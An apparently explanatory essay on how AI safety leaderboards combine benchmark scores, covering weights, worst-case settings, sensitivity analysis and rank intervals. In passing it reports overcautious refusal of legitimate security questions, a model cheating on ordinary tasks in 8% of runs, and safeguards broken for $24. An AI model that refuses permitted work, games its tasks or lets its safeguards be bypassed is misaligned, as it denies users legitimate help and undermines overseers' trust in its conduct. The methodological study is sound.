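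Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro benefits from a different omission in Stanford's HELM Safety, where higher scores indicate greater safety. The Future of Life Institute lists the model's results as 0.87, 0.93, 0.94, 0.75 and, on the bias test BBQ, 0.00. The published average of 0.87 is the mean of the first four, and including the zero would lower it to 0.70. Leaving out the zero may be right, since it suggests a technical fault. Random guessing among BBQ's three possible answers would get about a third right. But the omission raises Gemini from seventh to joint fourth of eight models.

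A leaderboard's makers can avoid this problem by ranking models only on tests they have all taken, or by listing incomplete entries without a rank. Readers who have the individual scores can check the arithmetic. For example, an average must lie between the lowest and highest scores that go into it, whatever their weights. On AIR-Bench, another Stanford benchmark, the same evidence gives Gemini an average of 0.77 although its four category scores range from 0.81 to 0.85, so at least one of those figures must be wrong or come from a different calculation.

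### A rule that readers can change

Emmerson and colleagues designed the Systemic Risk Index to make its aggregation rule visible. Each of the 1,188 test items appears in its original wording, in a simulated deployment, and with four kinds of small change: a paraphrase, a shift between formal and casual language, a different framing of the request, and a follow-up message asking the model to reconsider. The score excludes results from the original wording because the models' training data may include public benchmark items.

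A switch sets how the dashboard combines a model's scores on the altered versions of each item. The average setting counts all the versions. The worst-case setting takes the model's lowest score on any altered version of each item, then averages those lowest scores across items. A model that refuses four versions of a dangerous request and answers the fifth therefore gets no credit for the refusals, though it can still make up for that item by doing well on others.

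The models' worst-case scores are 14 to 37 points lower than their average scores. Claude Sonnet 5 drops the least, from 87.9 to 73.1, and the small Llama 3.1 8B drops the most, from 72.4 to 35.8. The two rankings are nearly identical, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99 and no model moving more than two places. But the worst-case scores make the models look less safe and change the gaps between them. Llama 3.1 8B is level with Google's Gemma 4 31B on average scores but 14 points behind in the worst-case setting, because Llama's behavior depends much more on how someone phrases the request.

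Some of the fall from the average score to the worst-case score is arithmetic. A model that has a 90% chance of handling each version of a request safely, independently of the others, has an average score of 90. With five versions per item, it handles all five safely only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time, and with ten versions, it handles all ten safely only 35% of the time. If the model instead always failed on the same tenth of the items and passed the rest, its worst-case score would also be 90. The gap between the two scores therefore measures inconsistency, and it grows with the number of versions tried. Worst-case scores from different leaderboards can be compared only if the leaderboards tried the same number of versions per item.

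The company scores in the index's overview, such as Anthropic's 73.5, match the worst-case setting. The two Anthropic models score about 73 in that setting and 88 to 90 on average. A reader who didn't notice the switch between worst-case and average scores could form a much better or worse impression of the whole industry.

The overview then combines four risk categories with an arithmetic mean, and a different rule would change a few positions. xAI ranks third, narrowly ahead of Z.ai, but its lowest category score is 41.4, for harmful manipulation, while Z.ai's lowest is 48.1. Z.ai would rank above xAI by geometric mean (58.9 to 58.4), closeness to the ideal point or lowest category score. Ranking by lowest category score would also put Alibaba above Google.

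The rest of the order depends little on how the category scores are combined. Anthropic has the highest score in all four categories, so it would rank first under any reasonable method. In 31 of the 36 pairs of companies, one company does at least as well as the other in every category, compared with three of 21 pairs of models in the Risk Index. This is probably because many of the benchmarks in the Systemic Risk Index test whether a model declines a harmful request, so a cautious model tends to do well in every category. Category results conflict more often in the Risk Index, so its ranking depends more on the use of the mean.

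### Counting usefulness and capability

If caution drives many of the results, a model could raise its rank by refusing legitimate requests. The Systemic Risk Index tests for this with legitimate security questions that a model should answer. Anthropic's models scored 54.6, the lowest of the nine companies, and Mistral's scored 98.8, the highest. Excluding xAI, the companies' order on this test is the exact reverse of their overall order.

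Emmerson and colleagues display the result for refusals of honest questions but leave it out of the score, because such refusals are not a systemic risk. Averaging it with the three scored benchmarks on cyberattacks would move xAI to first place in that category with 72.6, ahead of Anthropic with 68.6 and OpenAI with 67.5. Whether this would improve the score depends on the reader. A company buying an assistant for its security staff is worse off when the model refuses legitimate work, while an official concerned with preventing attacks may accept many needless refusals.

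*Toward a safer future* (2026), by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced a Safety Index that combines five evaluations. The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on the first.

A leaderboard can average how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones. A model that refuses everything can still win, depending on the kind of mean and the weights. Suppose the refusal rate on harmful requests counted for two thirds of an arithmetic mean. A model that refused every request would score 67, ahead of one that refused 60% of harmful requests and answered 75% of harmless ones, which would score 65. A geometric mean would give the model that always refuses a zero, because it answers no harmless requests.

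Artificial Analysis also limited the first version of the index to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgment. This makes the index narrower but the average easier to defend, because readers are less likely to disagree about what counts as a good result.

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, ranked 26 models with a score meant to reward a balance between safety and capability. They rejected the simple average because it gives as much credit for raising one score alone as for splitting the same gain between both. They also considered the root mean square, which favors lopsided models because it squares the scores before averaging them. They chose to score each model by how close it comes to perfect safety and capability. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model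 with 0.9 for safety and 0.5 for capability has an average of 0.70, the same as a model with 0.7 for both. Under their rule, the first model gets 0.64 and the balanced model still gets 0.70.

The formula treats safety and capability the same, so a model with 0.5 for safety and 0.9 for capability also gets 0.64. Greater capability can still make up for less safety, but the increase may need to be larger than the drop. A model that falls from 0.7 to 0.6 on safety has to raise its capability from 0.7 to about 0.86 to keep the same overall score. The formula also doesn't require balanced results across the safety tests. Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked first despite doing poorly on a test of whether attackers could extract its hidden instructions.

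The capability setting in the Systemic Risk Index works in the opposite direction. Readers use a slider to set a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and the dashboard combines the safety score *s* with a capability score *c*:

$$\text{score}(w) = s^{1-w} \times (100 - c)^{w}$$

At *w* = 0 the score depends only on safety, and at *w* = 1 only on lack of capability. Suppose one model has *s* = 75 and *c* = 70, and a weaker, less safe one has *s* = 60 and *c* = 40. At *w* = 0 the stronger model leads by 75 to 60. At *w* = 0.5 it scores √(75 × 30), or about 47, while the weaker model scores √(60 × 60), or 60. The weaker model ranks higher once *w* passes about 0.24. With the same numbers, the formula of Li and colleagues puts the stronger model well ahead, by 0.72 to 0.49.

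If harm requires both the willingness and the ability to cause it, risk should depend on the product of the two, (100 − *s*) × *c*. A perfectly safe model would then pose no risk, however capable it was. But under the slider formula with *w* = 0.5, a model with a perfect safety score and a capability of 70 gets 55, below the 60 of the weaker model that failed many of its tests. This makes sense only if the capable model is likely to fail in ways the tests didn't cover. That is a reasonable worry, but the deduction for capability then reflects distrust of the tests, and a reader could easily mistake it for a finding about the model's behavior.

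### When to use one number

A single number is easy to notice, remember and use. Someone choosing a model has to weigh its strengths against its weaknesses. Without an aggregate score, each reader of a leaderboard has to do this informally, perhaps by giving most weight to whichever test is at the top of the page. A published formula is at least consistent, and other people can recalculate the score and object to how it was calculated.

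The alternative is to publish the results separately. The safety testing company Gray Swan does this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has reports on 78 models and results for 17 benchmarks. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it lists a 5.7% chance that one attack gets help with chemical weapons, a 6.2% chance for biological weapons, and 8.0% of runs in which the model cheated on an ordinary task. These figures are clear separately, but their average, 6.6%, has no plain meaning because it mixes rates of successful attacks with a rate of cheating. However, a reader choosing among the 78 models has to compare many separate results, and a developer can advertise whichever benchmark its model leads.

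A leaderboard can also compare models on two scores without merging them. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes a "Risk Pareto Frontier", the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. This identifies the models of most concern without deciding how to weigh capability against safety. But it doesn't rank the models within the set, so it is more useful to a regulator deciding which models to examine than to a customer who needs one answer.

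The arithmetic mean works best when the tests measure similar things and the failures cause similar, limited harm that adds up. For a chatbot's everyday errors, fewer mistakes on one topic can reasonably offset more on another, ideally with weights that reflect how common and how serious the mistakes are. The mean also reduces the effect of a faulty result. If Gemini's zero on BBQ was a technical error, including it lowered the average of five tests by 0.17, whereas using the minimum would have made the model's overall score zero.

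The case for the minimum is strongest when a single failure could be catastrophic or when an attacker can choose where to strike. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that breaking Grok 4.5's safeguards in its weakest domain cost $24. Strong protection in other domains would not stop an attacker willing to settle for that one. The announcement's subtitle applies this reasoning to the whole industry, calling frontier AI "only as safe as its weakest model", because an attacker can also choose the model. But a person who wants help with a biological weapon gains nothing from weak safeguards against hacking, so for a specific threat, the score for that threat is more informative than either the mean or the minimum.

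Leaderboard makers who want a headline number can print the worst result next to it, at the same size, so that the headline hides less. GPT-5.5's entry in the Risk Index would then read "42 overall, 84 on virology", and readers would see both numbers without clicking anything. A switch between worst-case and average scores, like the one in the Systemic Risk Index, offers more detail, but only to readers who use it and understand it. Of the 21 volunteers who tried that dashboard, 14 agreed that they understood how the choice could change the interpretation of a ranking.

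## Setting the weights of the categories

Every average has weights, whether or not its makers announce them. If a leaderboard has category scores $x_1$ to $x_n$, its aggregate score is

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

where the category weights $w_1$ to $w_n$ add up to 1. A plain mean of four categories gives each a weight of 0.25. The weights act as exchange rates. If cyberattacks have twice the weight of manipulation, a model that gains one point on cyberattacks can lose two on manipulation and keep the same score.

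The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) is a guide to building indices, mainly for comparing countries. It describes weights as "essentially value judgements", whatever method produces them, and points out that equal weighting is itself a choice of weights.

### How the weights decide third place

xAI ranks third in the Systemic Risk Index with 59.6, just ahead of Z.ai with 59.3. Emmerson and colleagues give the four risk categories equal weight.

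| Category | xAI | Z.ai | xAI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 65.4 | 62.8 | +2.6 |
| Cyber offence | 71.2 | 61.1 | +10.1 |
| Loss of control | 60.2 | 65.0 | −4.8 |
| Harmful manipulation | 41.4 | 48.1 | −6.7 |
| **Sum** | 238.2 | 237.0 | +1.2 |

Dividing each sum by four gives the published scores. To double the weight of a category, add its score a second time and divide by five. With loss of control doubled, the scores are

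$$\text{xAI} = \frac{238.2 + 60.2}{5} = 59.7 \qquad \text{Z.ai} = \frac{237.0 + 65.0}{5} = 60.4$$

and with cyber offence doubled, they are

$$\text{xAI} = \frac{238.2 + 71.2}{5} = 61.9 \qquad \text{Z.ai} = \frac{237.0 + 61.1}{5} = 59.6$$

Doubling the weight of the weapons category also keeps xAI ahead, by 60.7 to 60.0, while doubling the weight of manipulation puts Z.ai ahead, by 57.0 to 55.9. Much smaller changes can reverse the order. Z.ai takes third place once loss of control counts for slightly more than 29% of the score instead of 25%, with the other three categories sharing the rest equally. For manipulation, the threshold is about 28%.

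More testing would not settle which of these weightings is right. Someone who worries mostly about hackers and someone who worries mostly about losing control of AI can accept all eight category scores and still disagree about which company should rank higher.

### Weights that nobody announced

The number of tests in a category can set its weight. If a leaderboard averages all its tests together, a category with more tests has more influence. The usual remedy is to average within each category first and then across categories. *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, a paper about training data for language models, uses this method to score its models. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) gives the formula as

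$$s = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\left(\frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{t \in T_c} s_t\right)$$

where $C$ is the set of categories, $T_c$ is the set of tests in category $c$, and $s_t$ is the score on test $t$.

The Systemic Risk Index follows the same method, so its benchmarks have very different weights even though its categories are weighted equally. Its score for loss of control comes from a single benchmark of forced-choice questions, such as whether the model wants power or survival, and that benchmark has a weight of 25%. Manipulation has 11 benchmarks, each with a weight of 2.3%. If all 17 scored benchmarks counted equally, manipulation would make up 65% of the score and loss of control 6%. Z.ai would then lead xAI by 53.1 to 50.6, and the other seven companies would keep their places.

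Averaging within categories first also makes the result depend on where the boundaries between categories are drawn. If the index split cyber offence into two categories and each company scored the same in both, cyber offence would have two of five equal shares, or 40%, the same as if its weight had doubled. The index takes its four categories from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so its makers did not draw the boundaries to suit any company. But the code's requirement that companies assess all four risks does not mean that the risks matter equally.

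Overlapping tests can count the same thing twice. Three of the 11 manipulation benchmarks use similar human-rights scenarios, so that topic gets three times the weight of a topic with one benchmark. The OECD suggests checking for strong correlations between measures but warns against relying on correlations alone. In one index of businesses' internet readiness, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. Whether to count these as one thing or two depends on what the index is meant to measure.

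The spread of the scores matters as well. If all companies scored the same in a category, it could not affect their order, however large its weight. In the Systemic Risk Index, scores range from 9.4 to 85.7 for weapons but only from 26.7 to 59.8 for manipulation. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, describe an older measure of a category's actual influence, called its effective weight:

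$$e_i = \frac{\text{cov}(y,\, w_ix_i)}{\text{var}(y)}$$

Here $y$ is the aggregate score, and $e_i$ is the share of its variation that comes from category $i$. For the Systemic Risk Index, the effective weights are about 34% for weapons, 30% for cyber offence, 22% for loss of control and 14% for manipulation. Weapons therefore accounts for more than twice as much of the variation between companies as manipulation, although both have a stated weight of 25%.

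Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a university dean who wants publications, teaching and administration to count equally. If the scores for publications have seven times the variance of the others and the three are unrelated, publications account for 78% of the variation in the average and the other two for 11% each. (The paper gives less than 2% each, which does not follow from its own assumptions.) The dean could rescale the three so that they vary equally, but correlations between them can still make their influence unequal. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other, the average will correlate much more strongly with each of them than with publications. In the 2008 university ranking of the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the ratio of teachers to students had a stated weight of 20% but only about 9% of the influence.

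Rescaling the four categories of the Systemic Risk Index so that scores vary equally in each would put Z.ai ahead of xAI. This wouldn't necessarily improve the index. The wide gaps between scores on weapons may reflect large real differences in safety, and rescaling would shrink those gaps while magnifying smaller ones on manipulation. Each company's score would also depend on which other companies were in the table.

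When category scores are strongly correlated, the categories' weights matter less. The 2009 Human Development Index, which ranks countries, gave its four indicators weights from 11% to 33%. All four had about the same influence, because countries that did well on one usually did well on the others. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". In the Systemic Risk Index, each category's correlation with the overall score is similarly high, between 0.93 and 0.99.

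A category's effective weight also depends on how the scores are combined. *PRISM-VLM* (2026) presents a benchmark for small models that process images and text. The benchmark combines scores for seven properties using the harmonic mean, which gives low scores extra influence. Each property has a nominal weight of 14%, but across 42 models, two had average effective weights of 29% and 26% because the models usually scored lowest on them.

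### How visitors' questions set the weights on Arena

Arena's overall ranking counts votes on all topics together, so a topic's weight depends on how often visitors ask about it. Jung and colleagues analyzed 135,634 judgments on 53 models, collected from April to July 2025. They had an AI model summarize the topic of each prompt, sorted the summaries into 400 clusters, and grouped the clusters into 53 categories and eight broad areas, making some corrections by hand.

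About 30% of the prompts on Arena are about programming and AI. Nobody at Arena chose that share, which reflects who visits the site. More than 1,000 prompts were greetings such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner 79% of the time, although the answers often barely differed. In another 205 prompts, users asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". A vote on any of these prompts counts as much as a vote on a question about medicine.

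The researchers then ranked the models in each of the 53 categories and compared each ranking with the overall one. Spearman's correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage. It was 0.76 for simple factual questions, 0.70 for the visible part of websites, and 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics.

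Some of this disagreement is probably due to chance, because a single category has far fewer votes than the whole dataset. Jung and colleagues adjusted the win rates to reduce this problem. The low figure for websites also shows that the overall ranking isn't a good guide to every kind of programming, even though a large share of the prompts are about programming.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports a related result for tests with right and wrong answers. In pairs of models with similar overall accuracy, the median overall gap was 1.24 percentage points, but scores on individual subjects typically differed by an average of 4.70 points. Weights are therefore most likely to decide the order of models with close totals, which is also when readers are most likely to want a ranking to help them choose.

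### Expert discretion in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute lets each reviewer choose how to weight the indicators within a domain. Its six domains count equally, at 16.7% each, although the number of indicators per domain ranges from four to ten.

If a reviewer weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, each of the four in Existential Safety would account for 4.2% of the overall score and each of the ten in Information Sharing for 1.7%. A company's strategy for extreme risks would then count two and a half times as much as its openness about system prompts, the standing instructions it gives its models. Many readers would probably accept that, but they may be more surprised that military use of AI, one of nine indicators in Current Harms, would count for only 1.9%.

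These figures are only a baseline, however. A reviewer who considers one indicator decisive can base almost the whole grade on it, while another can ignore it. This lets experts respond to evidence that a fixed formula would miss, such as an unusually serious incident. But the institute doesn't publish the reviewers' weights, so outsiders can't work out how much any indicator counted. The institute acknowledges that reviewers' discretion is in tension with consistency across reviewers and domains.

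Reviewers' influence also varies, because some of them don't grade every domain. Each reviewer would supply a third of the score in a domain graded by three, but a seventh in a domain graded by all seven.

The weights of the domains have little effect on first place. Anthropic leads five domains, and OpenAI leads only Risk Assessment, where both companies have a C+. That domain would have to count for more than half of the overall score before OpenAI could overtake Anthropic. The order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud depends much more on the weights. They have the same letter grade in five domains, and in the sixth, Governance & Accountability, Alibaba Cloud has a D- and Z.ai an F. Z.ai still ranks higher, by 0.01 points, because of small differences in the underlying numbers that the letter grades don't show. Giving governance slightly more weight would probably reverse their order.

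### Equal, expert and severity weights

Equal weights are easy to explain, and nobody can accuse a leaderboard's makers of adjusting them to favor a company. But the OECD warns that equal weights can disguise a lack of evidence or agreement about what matters. They are a reasonable default if the makers can justify their choice of categories, since that choice then determines the weights.

Experts can set weights by budget allocation, in which each expert divides a fixed number of points, such as 100, among the indicators, giving more to those they consider more important. According to the OECD, this works best with no more than 10 to 12 indicators, because people struggle to divide points among a longer list. The AI Safety Index has too many indicators for this, but its seven reviewers could easily divide 100 points among its six domains. Publishing each reviewer's allocation would be more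 informative than publishing the average, which can hide disagreement. For example, cyberattacks would average 25 points if half of a panel gave them 50 and the other half gave them none.

A category may also not have the influence on the overall score that experts intended, because the spread and correlation of the scores alter it. The makers can calculate each category's actual influence, called its effective weight, and adjust the stated weights to bring the effective weights closer to what the experts intended. But Paruolo and colleagues found that in most of the indices they examined, no set of positive weights would have given every indicator its intended importance.

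A third method is to weight categories by how much harm a failure would cause, in line with the proposal to multiply the severity of a risk by its likelihood. Suppose failures involving weapons are 100 times as harmful as failures involving manipulation, and failures in the other two categories are 10 times as harmful. Weapons then account for 83% of the score, and xAI leads Z.ai by 2.5 points. If the weights for weapons and loss of control are swapped, Z.ai leads by 3.0 points.

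Nobody can yet measure the harm from a loss of control well enough to choose between these assumptions. Severity weights therefore depend on judgment as much as expert weights do, but they give critics a specific estimate to challenge. They also tend to concentrate the score in one category. When one category accounts for 83% of an aggregate score, it would be simpler to publish that category's score alone.

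### Sensitivity analysis

No method can produce weights that everyone has to accept, but makers can find out which parts of their ranking depend on them. This is called sensitivity analysis. The procedure in the OECD's handbook covers all the choices behind an aggregate score, not just the weights:

1. List the choices that could reasonably have been different, such as which tests to include, how to fill in missing results, how to scale the scores, which weights to use and which aggregation rule to apply.
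2. Write down the reasonable alternatives for each choice and give each a probability. For weights, the alternatives could be the allocations of different experts, or a range such as 15% to 35% for each category.
3. Pick one alternative for every choice at random, then recalculate all the scores and ranks. Repeat this many times. Varying all the choices together shows how their effects combine.
4. For each entry, report the median rank and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. For the table as a whole, calculate the average number of places by which the $M$ entries move from their published ranks:

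$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{c=1}^{M}\left|\text{published rank}_c - \text{new rank}_c\right|$$

5. Find out which choice has the most effect. For a choice $X$ and an entry's rank $Y$, calculate

$$S_X = \frac{V\left(E(Y \mid X)\right)}{V(Y)}$$

Fixing $X$ at each of its alternatives in turn and averaging the rank over all the other choices gives one average per alternative. The numerator is the variance of these averages, and the denominator is the total variance of the rank. A result of 0.4 means that $X$ alone accounts for 40% of the variance in rank.

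6. Publish the results and explain any large movements. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* also asks makers to explain why particular entries gain or lose places when the assumptions change.

The OECD applied this procedure to 23 countries in the Technology Achievement Index, using weights from 20 experts. The leading countries stayed well apart from those at the bottom, but the ranks of countries in the middle varied a lot. The aggregation rule had the most influence, followed by which indicator was left out and which expert set the weights. With equal weights, Finland came first under an arithmetic mean, second under a geometric mean and third under a rule based on comparing countries in pairs. For most countries, more than half the variation in rank came from combinations of choices, which index makers would miss if they changed one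 choice at a time. The handbook concludes that the index is not a robust measure if the range of assumptions reflects real disagreement among experts.

Some AI benchmark makers now publish simpler versions of this analysis. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) tests how models adapt their style to a prompt. The same four models ranked highest under every combined score the researchers tried, but the order of the top three depended on the weights. *ATLAS* (2026) tests how models handle long texts. Its three leading models stayed near the top when the researchers changed or removed one category, but another model rose from 24th to 18th.

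The effect of the category weights on the Systemic Risk Index can be calculated exactly. In 31 pairs of companies, one company does at least as well as the other in every category, so no change of weights can reverse their order. The table shows the other five pairs, with every set of four weights that adds up to 100% counted as equally likely.

| Pair, with the published leader first | Published lead | Weightings that keep this order |
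|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Z.ai | 8.2 | More than 99.9% |
| OpenAI and xAI | 7.9 | 99% |
| Google and Alibaba | 2.6 | 95% |
| Meta and DeepSeek | 2.3 | 73% |
| xAI and Z.ai | 0.3 | 51% |

Under this assumption, xAI and Z.ai are almost equally likely to rank third. The size of a lead also doesn't reliably predict how well it survives a change of weights. Google's lead over Alibaba is similar to Meta's lead over DeepSeek, but it is much more secure, because Alibaba beats Google in only one category, by 1.7 points, while DeepSeek beats Meta in two, by 6.3 and 3.7 points. The calculation includes extreme weightings that few people would defend, such as 90% for one category, so a leaderboard's makers should use a narrower range in their own analysis if they can justify one.

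### Letting readers set the weights

A leaderboard's makers can let readers choose their own weights. Jung and colleagues built a tool that does this with the Arena data. Users select topics from a tree of categories, remove subtopics they don't need and give extra weight to important ones. They can also open any category to read its prompts. The tool recalculates the ranking and shows how often each model wins in each selected category.

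Ten people tried the tool in 45-minute video interviews. They included AI engineers, a security consultant, a university lecturer and a data analyst who worked on credit assessment. They had to choose one of ten models for a purpose such as customer service or tutoring, and explain the choice.

Participants changed which topics counted more than they fine-tuned the weights. One, choosing a model for mathematics education, kept high school and early university topics and removed more advanced ones. Another thought a broad category seemed relevant, then found that its subcategories included unrelated tasks. Two used the option to double a category's weight. The mathematics participant also discounted a model's poor results at comparing decimals, reasoning that students could do that themselves, but did so "in my head" without changing the settings, so the final ranking does not show this adjustment.

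One participant planned to agree on priorities with colleagues first, then use the resulting ranking to explain the choice of model. This is probably the best way to use such a tool, because people commit to their weights before they see which model ranks first.

The Systemic Risk Index has a slider for how much a model's capability counts, but readers can't change the weights of its four risk categories. Of the 21 volunteers who tried the dashboard, 16 agreed that they understood how changing the capability weight affects the ranking, and 14 agreed that they understood how the weights are determined.

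User-set weights suit readers with a specific purpose. A school choosing a chatbot may care a great deal about manipulation and very little about help with nuclear weapons, so a ranking with equal weights wouldn't match its priorities. But Jung and colleagues warn that users may choose settings that reflect narrow goals, an incomplete understanding or the biases of their organization. Their ten participants had no stake in which model won, but a company's marketing department does have a stake, and it can try many settings and advertise the best result. Using the same data, xAI could publish an accurate ranking with itself in third place, and so could Z.ai.

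How much the weights can change a ranking depends on the data. In the Systemic Risk Index, no set of weights moves Anthropic from first place or Mistral from last. xAI can pass OpenAI only if cyber offence counts for more than 78% of the score and the other categories share the rest equally, a weighting that would look odd to readers. Weights matter more in the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, because its tests more often rank models differently. Grok 4.3 would overtake Claude Opus 4.7 there if the test of harm in text adventure games counted for slightly more than half of the score.

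When readers set their own weights, they no longer share a single ranking. Two people who cite the same leaderboard may mean different rankings, and a regulator can't easily hold a company to a position that changes with the settings. Leaderboard makers can avoid much of this by publishing a default ranking, with weights fixed before they see the results, and showing each company's default rank beside its rank under the reader's weights. They can also print the weights on every custom ranking that a reader shares, so that a company advertising third place would have to show the weights that produced it.

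## Working out how certain the order is

Even if everyone agreed on the tests and their weights, some models might change places if they were tested on new prompts from the same source. Leaderboard makers can estimate how much of the order would stay the same, but the usual interval around each score is a poor guide to this.

### Comparing two failure rates

Suppose model A fails 12% of 500 prompts and model B fails 15% of a different 500. The standard 95% confidence interval for a failure rate $p$ on $n$ independent prompts is

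$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This gives 9.2% to 14.8% for A and 11.9% to 18.1% for B. The order of the models depends on the difference between them, which has its own interval:

$$(p_B - p_A) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

B fails 3 percentage points more often, plus or minus 4.2 points. The true difference could therefore be zero, or B could be slightly safer.

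With 1,000 prompts each, A's interval runs from 10.0% to 14.0% and B's from 12.8% to 17.2%. The intervals still overlap, but the difference is now 3.00 points plus or minus 2.99, which just excludes zero. A reader who checked only for overlap would wrongly conclude that the data can't distinguish the models.

Checking whether the intervals overlap is too strict a test because it adds the two margins of error. The intervals separate only if the gap is larger than 2.0 + 2.2, or 4.2 points. But chance would rarely push A's score down and B's score up by their full margins at once, so the margin for the difference is smaller, at √(2.01² + 2.21²), or 2.99 points. The intervals would stop overlapping only at about 2,000 prompts per model. Overlap therefore leaves open whether two models differ, although a gap between the intervals is good evidence that they do.

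Most benchmarks give every model the same prompts, which allows a better comparison. A sample that happens to contain many difficult prompts raises both failure rates, so much of this bad luck cancels out of the difference. Suppose A and B face the same 500 prompts and both fail 50 of them. A alone fails another 10, and B alone another 25. The failure rates are again 12% and 15%, but only the 35 prompts on which the models disagree help to separate them. If $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of prompts that only A and only B failed, the interval for the difference is

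$$\frac{b-a}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{a+b-\frac{(b-a)^2}{n}}$$

| Test | A's interval | B's interval | Interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts, 500 each | 9.2% to 14.8% | 11.9% to 18.1% | −1.2 to 7.2 points |
| Different prompts, 1,000 each | 10.0% to 14.0% | 12.8% to 17.2% | 0.01 to 5.99 points |
| The same 500 prompts | 9.2% to 14.8% | 11.9% to 18.1% | 0.7 to 5.3 points |

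The paired comparison separates the models with half as many prompts. How much pairing helps depends on how often the models fail on the same prompts. If their failures were unrelated, they would share only about nine, and pairing wouldn't help. Readers can't work this out from two scores and two margins of error, so a leaderboard's makers should publish the results for each prompt, or at least an interval for the gap between each model and the next.

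### When a model never fails

The standard formula is misleading when a model passes every test. With no failures in 300 prompts, it gives a failure rate of 0% plus or minus 0, as if the model could never fail. A better approach is to find the highest true failure rate that would still give a clean run 5% of the time. A model with failure rate $p$ passes 300 independent prompts with probability $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%. A true rate of 1% is therefore still just compatible with the result. A common shortcut for estimating this upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of prompts.

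At a failure rate of 1%, a million similar requests would produce 10,000 harmful answers. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 prompts without a failure. Small differences between failure rates near zero are also weak evidence of which model is safer. If two equally safe models each answered 300 prompts and failed three between them, one model would have all three failures about a quarter of the time.

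The 1% limit applies only to requests like those in the test, not to ones an attacker has designed to get past the safeguards.

### Rank intervals and fertility clinics

A rank interval is the range of positions for an entry that are consistent with the data. Marshall and Spiegelhalter, in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics* (1998), calculated rank intervals for 52 British clinics and explained their method with three imaginary ones. Clinic A has a success rate of 4% (confidence interval 3% to 5%), clinic B 5% (3% to 7%) and clinic C 6% (3% to 10%).

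A computer draws a plausible true rate for each clinic from a bell curve that matches its interval, then ranks the clinics by these rates. The first draw gave 4.69, 6.36 and 7.85 for A, B and C, which ranked C first. The second gave 4.01, 5.71 and 5.00, which ranked B first. After 10,000 draws, C had come first 70% of the time, B 21% and A 9%. For a 95% rank interval, the computer sorts a clinic's 10,000 simulated ranks and takes the 250th and the 9,750th as the endpoints.

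A benchmark's makers can estimate how certain the order is by resampling the prompts, a method called the bootstrap. If the benchmark has 500 prompts, they draw 500 at random from that set, allowing repeats, and recalculate every score and rank. They repeat this thousands of times. Keeping all the models' results on a prompt together preserves the benefit of comparing models on the same prompts.

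The real clinics' live birth rates, adjusted for patient mix, ranged from 4.9% to 23.7% per treatment, and 18 clinics were significantly above or below the national average. Even so, Marshall and Spiegelhalter could confidently place only one clinic in the bottom quarter and five in the top quarter. Bourne Hall, 25th from the bottom after 1,315 treatments, had a rank interval from 15th to 36th. Southmead General was sixth from the top, but it had only 82 treatments, so they could not confidently place it even in the top half. Changes in rank from one year to the next can also mislead. Sheffield Fertility Centre dropped 22 places between two years, although the fall in its success rate could have been due to chance.

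Rare events make ranks especially uncertain. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty register data* (Ranstam and Robertsson, 2010) reproduces a table from the Swedish knee replacement register in which one hospital ranked third after having to redo only two of 482 operations. Its rank interval ran from first to 27th. The same problem arises on safety leaderboards when good models rarely fail.

Lingsma, Eijkemans and Steyerberg (2009), in *Incorporating natural variation into IVF clinic league tables*, proposed a single number that takes chance into account. Their expected rank for entry $i$ is

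$$ER_i = 1 + \sum_{k \neq i} P(\text{entry } i \text{ is worse than entry } k)$$

An entry's expected rank is the average of its simulated ranks. For the three imaginary clinics, the expected ranks are 1.3 for C, 2.0 for B and 2.7 for A. Among 13 real Dutch clinics, those in fourth and fifth place had expected ranks of 5.0 and 5.1, so the data hardly separate them. But an expected rank doesn't show how uncertain an entry's position is. An entry with an expected rank of 5 could be almost certainly fifth, or it could belong almost anywhere in the table.

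Lingsma and colleagues also calculated rankability, the share of the variation between entries that reflects real differences:

$$\text{rankability} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true results across entries, and $s^2$ is the typical variance that chance adds to one entry's result. For the Dutch clinics, the ratio was 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.008), or about 0.9. For ten Dutch stroke centers it was only 0.55, even though the true differences between them were larger, because they had treated few patients. The researchers suggest 0.7 as a reasonable minimum but acknowledge that any threshold is a value judgment.

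A benchmark's makers can use the same calculation to check whether they have enough prompts. With 500 prompts and failure rates of 12% to 15%, chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. If the models' true failure rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, rankability is 9 / (9 + 2.25), or 0.80. If that standard deviation is only 1 point, rankability falls to 0.31, and the makers would need about 5,000 prompts to raise it above 0.8.

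### Rank intervals for AI models

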